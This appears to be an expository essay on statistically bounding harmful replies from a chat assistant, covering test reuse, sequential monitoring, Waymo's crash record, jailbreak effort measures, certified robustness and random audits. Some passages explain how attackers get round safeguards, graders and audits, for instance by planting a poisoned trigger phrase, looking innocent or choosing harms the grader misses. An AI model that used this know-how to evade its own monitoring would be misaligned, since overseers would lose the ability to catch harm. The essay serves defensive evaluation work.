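The original test limits the first term to one in 10,000. None of the 30,000 new replies was both changed and harmful, so the second term is also at most one in 10,000. Together they give the new version a bound of two in 10,000, or 2,000 harmful conversations a day. The 2% affects how much the graders have to read, but not the bound.

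Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the company can be only 90% confident that both hold. Keeping the joint confidence at 95% raises the bound to about 2.5 in 10,000. (Adding the limits is valid however the two samples are related. If the samples are independent, the company can treat them as a single test of the sum, which brings the bound back to one in 10,000 at 95% confidence.)

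It is hard to decide what counts as a changed reply. The assistant samples its words, so two runs of the same version seldom match exactly, and a strict comparison would flag nearly every reply and save no grading. A looser comparison might treat "5 mg" and "50 mg" as the same answer, and the bound is invalid if the program wrongly marks a harmful reply as unchanged. The company can at least measure the background variation by running the old version twice and comparing the replies. If 1.5% of them differ materially, most of the 2% comes from sampling rather than the update.

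Longer conversations are harder to compare, since a user who gets a different first reply may ask a different second question.

### When the test becomes the target

The company could also have replayed the original 30,000 conversations with the new version. If all the replies were either unchanged or regraded as harmless, the new version would have its own test with no harmful replies, and the bound would stay at one in 10,000. But this works only if nobody used those conversations to make the update.

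Suppose an early version of an assistant does harm in one conversation in 1,000, so that 30 of the 30,000 test conversations are harmful. Developers read the 30, add a rule for each, and replay the whole set until the count is zero. If each rule covers only one wording, the true rate is still almost one in 1,000, and a fresh sample of 30,000 would contain about 30 new failures. After this tuning, a count of zero shows only that the assistant no longer fails on the replayed conversations, which would also be true of an assistant that had memorised 30,000 safe replies.

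The original failures give some information about the failure rate after the repairs. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that he credited to Alan Turing. Applied here, it estimates the remaining failure rate as the number of causes that appeared exactly once, divided by the sample size. This assumes that each repair completely removes its cause. If the 30 failures had 30 different causes, the estimate is 30 in 30,000, the same as before the repairs. If three causes produced ten failures each, the estimate is zero.

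The simplest remedy is to draw a fresh sample after every round of tuning. The company has plenty of traffic to draw from, but it has to pay for the grading again.

If it must reuse a sample, it can hide the results. Suppose an outside tester keeps the 30,000 conversations secret, tells the developers only "pass" or "fail", and stops at the first pass. Up to 100 versions may try. To keep the total chance of wrongly passing a bad version at 5%, the tester has to allow each attempt only 0.05%. The bound becomes

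$$\frac{\ln 2000}{30{,}000}\approx\frac{1}{4{,}000},$$

which is 2.5 times the bound for a single attempt. The calculation fails if developers learn which conversations went wrong.

The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, gives developers a score instead of only a pass or a fail. Developers work freely on one dataset while a program keeps a second one hidden. When they ask how a new version performs, the program compares the version's scores on the two datasets. If the scores roughly agree, the program returns the one from the developers' own dataset, which reveals very little about the hidden one. Otherwise, it returns the score from the hidden dataset with random noise added. Developers can ask a very large number of questions, but the hidden dataset is used up after a limited number of them expose a disagreement.

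This works well for comparing accuracies of 80% and 85%, but it is little help with rare harms because the original guarantee allows an error of order $1/\sqrt n$. For 30,000 conversations, that error is about 0.6%, or 58 times the bound for a test of the same size with no failures. The guarded set also becomes outdated as users change.

### Tests that allow continuous monitoring

A company that keeps updating its assistant will want to check it every day. If each daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company will more likely than not get a false alarm within two weeks. Statisticians have developed tests that stay valid however often someone looks at the results.

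One way to understand these tests is as a bet against the safety claim. Suppose the claim is that the failure rate never exceeds $p_0$, which is one in 10,000, and the company wants to know if it rises to $p_1$, which is one in 1,000. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and multiplies it by

$$\frac{p_1}{p_0}=10\ \text{ after a failure,}\qquad \frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\approx0.9991\ \text{ after a clean conversation.}$$

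If the claim is true, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's money does not grow on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The company can therefore check the gambler's money after every conversation and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

The proof allows the system to change and conversations to depend on one another. The failure probability may change with every update, as long as it never rises above $p_0$ given everything that has happened so far.

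If the true rate is one in 1,000 from the start, the alarm goes off after about 2,100 graded conversations. But if the assistant first has 30,000 clean conversations and a bad update then raises the rate to one in 1,000, the alarm takes about 21,000 more, because the gambler has lost almost all the money and has to win it back. A smaller deterioration, to two in 10,000, would probably never trigger this alarm. Dividing the dollar among several bets, each suited to a different rate, helps detect such smaller changes.

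To react faster, the company can give the gambler a new dollar after each known update. For unannounced changes, it can top up the stake whenever it falls below $1, a method that E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Topping up makes false alarms inevitable, so the company chooses how rare they should be. If the alarm is set at $10 million, false alarms are on average at least 10 million graded conversations apart, or about 11 months if graders read 30,000 a day. If the rate of harm jumps to one in 1,000 conversations, detecting the change takes about 11,500 graded conversations. Graders would read that many in less than half a day, but the assistant would do harm about 3,800 times in the meantime.

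### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis have the best public safety record of any learned system that changes while in use. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas, adjusted for where in each area its cars drive:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
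|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, because the 95% upper bound on the crash rate after three crashes is only 13% of the human rate.

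Waymo pools the miles from all its software and hardware releases because separating them would leave too little data for each release. It says that researchers commonly pool data this way, for example when they combine data on several manufacturers' automatic emergency brakes to study the technology as a whole. Recent releases account for much of Waymo's mileage. The total was just over 220 million miles in March (Waymo, 2026), so nearly a fifth of the record comes from the following three months.

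A bad release can still go unnoticed in a pooled record. Waymo reported that its fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in early 2026. If one release had driven 5 million of the 271 million miles and caused injury crashes as often as human drivers do, the overall reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%.

Waymo judges each new release beforehand through a separate safety process, not by the pooled figures. It uses the crash record to check whether that process works. This is reasonable, but confidence in the next release then depends on the process continuing to work as well as it has so far.

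The conditions Waymo drives in are changing as well. In July 2026 it was preparing driverless service in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. It had also begun testing its system in a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Neither Waymo's crash record nor the human benchmark it is compared with includes much snow, which is common in Denver, and the comparison also leaves out freeways.

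Deaths are still too rare for Waymo to detect a difference over the miles it has driven, so it does not report them separately. Its total mileage is close to the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths and the car does not change.

Independent researchers also found fewer crashes in an earlier, smaller part of the record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) summarizes the institute's research on about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police and 81% fewer injury crashes. The difference in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

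The researchers had to discard hundreds of duplicate reports and then judge which of 736 crashes a person would have reported. They concluded that current data collection could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The study counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise, another operator, but could not calculate their crash rate.

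## Opponents who search for failures

Hardly anyone on the road is trying to make a Waymo car crash, so past traffic is a fair guide to the hazards its cars will meet. But some users of a chat assistant want a harmful answer and will look for an input that produces one.

Suppose one particular phrase always makes the assistant do harm, and ordinary users type it in one conversation in a trillion. A random sample of 30,000 conversations has about a one in 33 million chance of including it. Even at 10 million conversations a day, ordinary users would type it about once in 270 years. But someone who knows the phrase, perhaps because they planted it by data poisoning, can cause the harm in one attempt.

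An average-case claim is about the failure rate $\sum_x P(x)F(x)$, which weights each input by how often it occurs. A worst-case claim is about $\max_x F(x)$, the failure probability of the most dangerous input, however rare it is. A bound on the failure rate does little to limit the worst case. If the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, there can still be an input that always causes harm, as long as it makes up no more than one in 10,000 queries. Tail forecasts don't bound the worst case either, because they estimate the worst of a given number of random queries, not the worst query that exists.

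Security researchers distinguished random failures from attacks long before language models. In *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche accept independent random failures as a model for hardware faults and, roughly, for most software bugs, but mark it "Not OK for attacks".

### Attempts that build on earlier answers

The average rate does matter against an unskilled opponent who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000.

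An opponent who learns from each attempt does better than one who guesses at random. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 combinations. Someone who guesses at random and forgets each guess has a 63% chance of opening it within 10,000 tries. Someone who keeps a list of the combinations already tried is certain to open it within that number. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, 40 tries are enough. In all three cases, the lock's failure rate on random combinations is the same, 1 in 10,000.

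In general, the chance that a system survives $k$ attempts is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the chance that attempt $i$ succeeds, given that the earlier ones failed and what the opponent learned from them. A test on random inputs gives no information about how $h_i$ changes. Defences that held against fixed sets of attacks have often failed once opponents adapted to them, as *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found for language-model agents and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount for image classifiers.

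It is also hard to predict the success rate over many attempts from the rate over a few. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past safeguards about half the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be 6.7%, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. But if attacks always worked on half the targets and never on the rest, attackers given 100 attempts would still succeed only half the time.

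### Effort in place of time

Statistics can still describe how much work a particular kind of attacker needed. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, asked what should take the place of operating time in a security claim. Time is a poor choice, because a system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it. They proposed the attacker's effort, which can include money, hours, skill and practice on a different system. If $E$ is the effort needed for the next breach, the counterpart of reliability is

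$$R(e)=P(E>e),$$

the probability that the system withstands an attack of effort $e$.

Reliability engineers often assume that a system's failure rate stays constant while it runs. Littlewood and colleagues gave reasons to doubt that attacks succeed at a constant rate. Attackers try their best ideas first, which makes later effort less productive, but they also learn, which makes it more productive. Nobody knew whether these effects might cancel out. Attackers also invent methods that neither they nor the system's owner foresaw, so security never has the fixed operational profile that a reliability claim relies on.

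The effort of several attackers is also hard to add up. If they worked independently at a constant rate of success, a thousand people spending an hour each would be as dangerous as one person spending a thousand hours. Real attackers may be less dangerous than this if they all try the same obvious ideas, or more dangerous if they share what they learn. Littlewood and colleagues suggested experiments with "tame" attackers to settle such questions, and Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues followed with two experiments on how to measure effort and reward in *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995).

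AI evaluators now publish how long it takes them to find a failure. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The institute's experts searched each for a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested up to then.

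The comparison is good evidence of improvement but a weak measure of its size. If both systems took the same effort to breach on average, and attackers succeeded at a constant rate, a gap this large in this direction would occur about 2% of the time. But each system was breached only once, so the averages are very uncertain. Assuming a constant rate of success, a single time of 7 hours gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.3 to 136 hours for the average. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute called attack time "a pretty rough metric".

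The 7-hour figure also applies only to those experts, that system and that subject. UK AISI expects novices to need far longer, and found other subjects often much easier to attack. The figure is also only the time to the first breach. Once somebody publishes a method that works, the next person needs a few minutes, until the developer blocks it.

A cost in dollars has similar limits. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with combinations of known, mostly public jailbreak techniques. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, report how many such combinations they found:

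| Model | Among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by experts | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Six percent of the random combinations worked against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the combinations the experts made from the same building blocks. An attack's success rate therefore depends on the attacker as well as the model, just as a model's failure rate depends partly on its users.

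For the two models with no successes, the dollar figure is a statistical lower limit, calculated for an attacker who searches at random with FAR.AI's tools. None of the 1,000 random combinations tested worked, so by the failure-free bound, at most 0.3% of all combinations work. The pool held more than 100 million combinations, so if the 1,000 were a representative sample of the pool, up to 300,000 working ones could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adjusts an attack in response to the model's answers. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), accordingly says the result is "not a certificate of safety".

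Evaluators can report more than a single figure for the effort an attack takes. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) borrows the survival curve from medicine and plots the share of harmful goals that an attacker has not yet achieved after one strategy, two strategies and so on. Suppose an attacker tries up to ten strategies per goal and achieves half the goals against each of two assistants, always with the first strategy against one and always with the tenth against the other. Both assistants get the same final score, but the curves show that the second takes much more work to break.

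None of these searches estimates how often harm will occur in ordinary use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to arise in practice and miss others because it looked in the wrong place.

### Guarantees for every input in a set

A developer can try to prove that no input in a stated set will cause a failure, instead of measuring attackers. Randomised smoothing does this for classifiers, such as programs that label photographs. The developer makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to every pixel value, drawn separately from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The classifier labels each copy, and the developer uses the most common label.

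Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the winner stays the same for every change to the photograph smaller than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right].$$

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. If there are two labels, and $p_A=0.9$ and $\sigma=0.5$, the radius is 0.64.

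To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud around the photograph. An opponent who changes the photograph by a distance $d$ moves the whole cloud by $d$. Of all the classifiers that give label A to 90% of the original cloud, the one that suffers most has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of A falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(1.28-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

which reaches one half when $d=1.28\,\sigma=0.64$. Any other classifier, however complicated, keeps at least as large a share. The proof needs no assumption about how the opponent picks the change.

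The developer has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling. If all $n$ noisy copies get the same label, the failure-free bound applies. At 99.9% confidence, 30,000 agreeing copies certify a radius of 3.5 times $\sigma$, and a radius of 4 times $\sigma$ requires more than 200,000. The confidence level refers to the random noise the developer adds, so it doesn't depend on who sent the photograph or why.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled 49% of the photographs with a guaranteed radius of 0.5, and 12% with a radius of 3. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the classifier less accurate. Its ordinary accuracy was 67% at the noise level that was best for a radius of 0.5, and 44% at the level that was best for a radius of 3. The guarantee covers only small changes to a photograph, so it does not apply if an opponent substitutes a different one.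 A radius of 1 allows an opponent to change one pixel value across its full range, or 1,000 values by about 3% of that range each.

The problem is worse for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that words come from a list, so adding numerical noise to one has no meaning. Researchers therefore delete, mask or replace words at random, and the guarantee covers texts that differ from the original in a few words. *CluCERT* (2025), which presents one such method, notes that smoothing has had limited use on text and that running a large model so many times takes a lot of computation.

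Suppose a method certifies a 100-word request against any three word replacements from a vocabulary of 50,000. The certificate covers about $2\times10^{19}$ texts, far more than anyone could test, but there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of that length. It doesn't cover a sentence that asks for the same thing but shares no words with the original. It also covers some texts for which the assistant's answer should change. For example, replacing "5" with "50" in a question about a dose can turn a safe request into a dangerous one.

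The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that, for models that handle both images and text, certificates mostly suit single components, such as the part that processes an image. Current guarantees largely don't cover writing answers or following instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress on the worst-case robustness of general-purpose systems as slow.

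A developer can prove more about a system's actions than about its words, as with the few lines of code that cap a refund at $100. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) proves for one system that no input text can authorise an action. Adaptive attackers, including one with full inside knowledge, never got a text to authorise one. The paper only measures the system's resistance to instructions planted in the text it reads. The system resisted 94% of a fixed set of these instructions, and somewhat fewer when the attackers adapted. The proof would not stop the assistant from giving a parent the wrong dose, because the harm there is in the words.

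### Random audits

A company can also supply the randomness itself. Suppose it waits until each conversation has ended and then selects it for grading with a probability of 1%, by a draw that nobody outside can predict. If 300 conversations are harmful, the chance that the audit selects none of them is

$$0.99^{300}\approx 4.9\%.$$

This holds whatever the opponent's strategy. They can spread the 300 harmful conversations over many accounts, imitate ordinary users, or change their approach after every answer, but each conversation still has a 99% chance of escaping the audit, regardless of what happened before. The company doesn't need an operational profile, and the conversations don't have to be independent. If it audited every hundredth conversation instead, someone who knew the pattern could avoid the audit entirely.

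Randomness under the defender's control therefore survives an opponent better than randomness that the defender assumes in the world. Because the chat company drew its 30,000 conversations at random after they had taken place, its bound for that day would hold even if hostile users had written half the traffic. Extending the bound to the next day relies on users who have no reason to behave as they did before. (The online conformal monitor that sends prompts to people at random uses the same principle.)

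The audit is expensive, since 1% of the traffic is 100,000 conversations a day. The company might save money by auditing 5% of the conversations that look suspicious and 0.5% of the rest. That helps against careless users, but an opponent who knows how to look innocent faces only the lower rate, which leaves a 22% chance that none of 300 harmful conversations is audited.

The guarantee also depends on correct grading. As in failure-free testing, missed failures lower the effective rate. If the grader recognises only a share $s$ of the harmful conversations it reads, the rate here falls from 1% to $s$ times 1%.

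FAR.AI's automated grader missed 23.6% of the answers that people judged harmful. With that miss rate, the chance that 300 harmful conversations go unnoticed rises from 5% to 10%. Although the conversations to be graded are drawn at random, an opponent controls what they contain and can choose harms that the grader misses more often. The same grader missed 11% of the harmful answers about cyberattacks and 33% of those about biological weapons, and a 33% miss rate raises the chance to 13%. If the opponent finds a kind of harm that the grader never detects, $s$ is zero and the company could audit every conversation without noticing the harm.

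A 1% audit also offers little protection against a single irreversible act. It misses any given harmful conversation 99% of the time, and even when it selects the right one, the harm has already happened. For actions such as deleting a customer's records, the company has to check every case before the action goes ahead. This may take less work than the audit. If 1,000 conversations a day lead to such an action, checking them all takes a hundredth of the work of an audit that grades 100,000.

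Checking every action removes the chance that a harmful one goes unsampled, but the grader can still miss it. If the grader misses 23.6% of harmful actions, an opponent who makes three independent attempts has a 55% chance of at least one success. Closing the account after the first blocked attempt reduces that chance to 24%, provided that the opponent cannot open another account.
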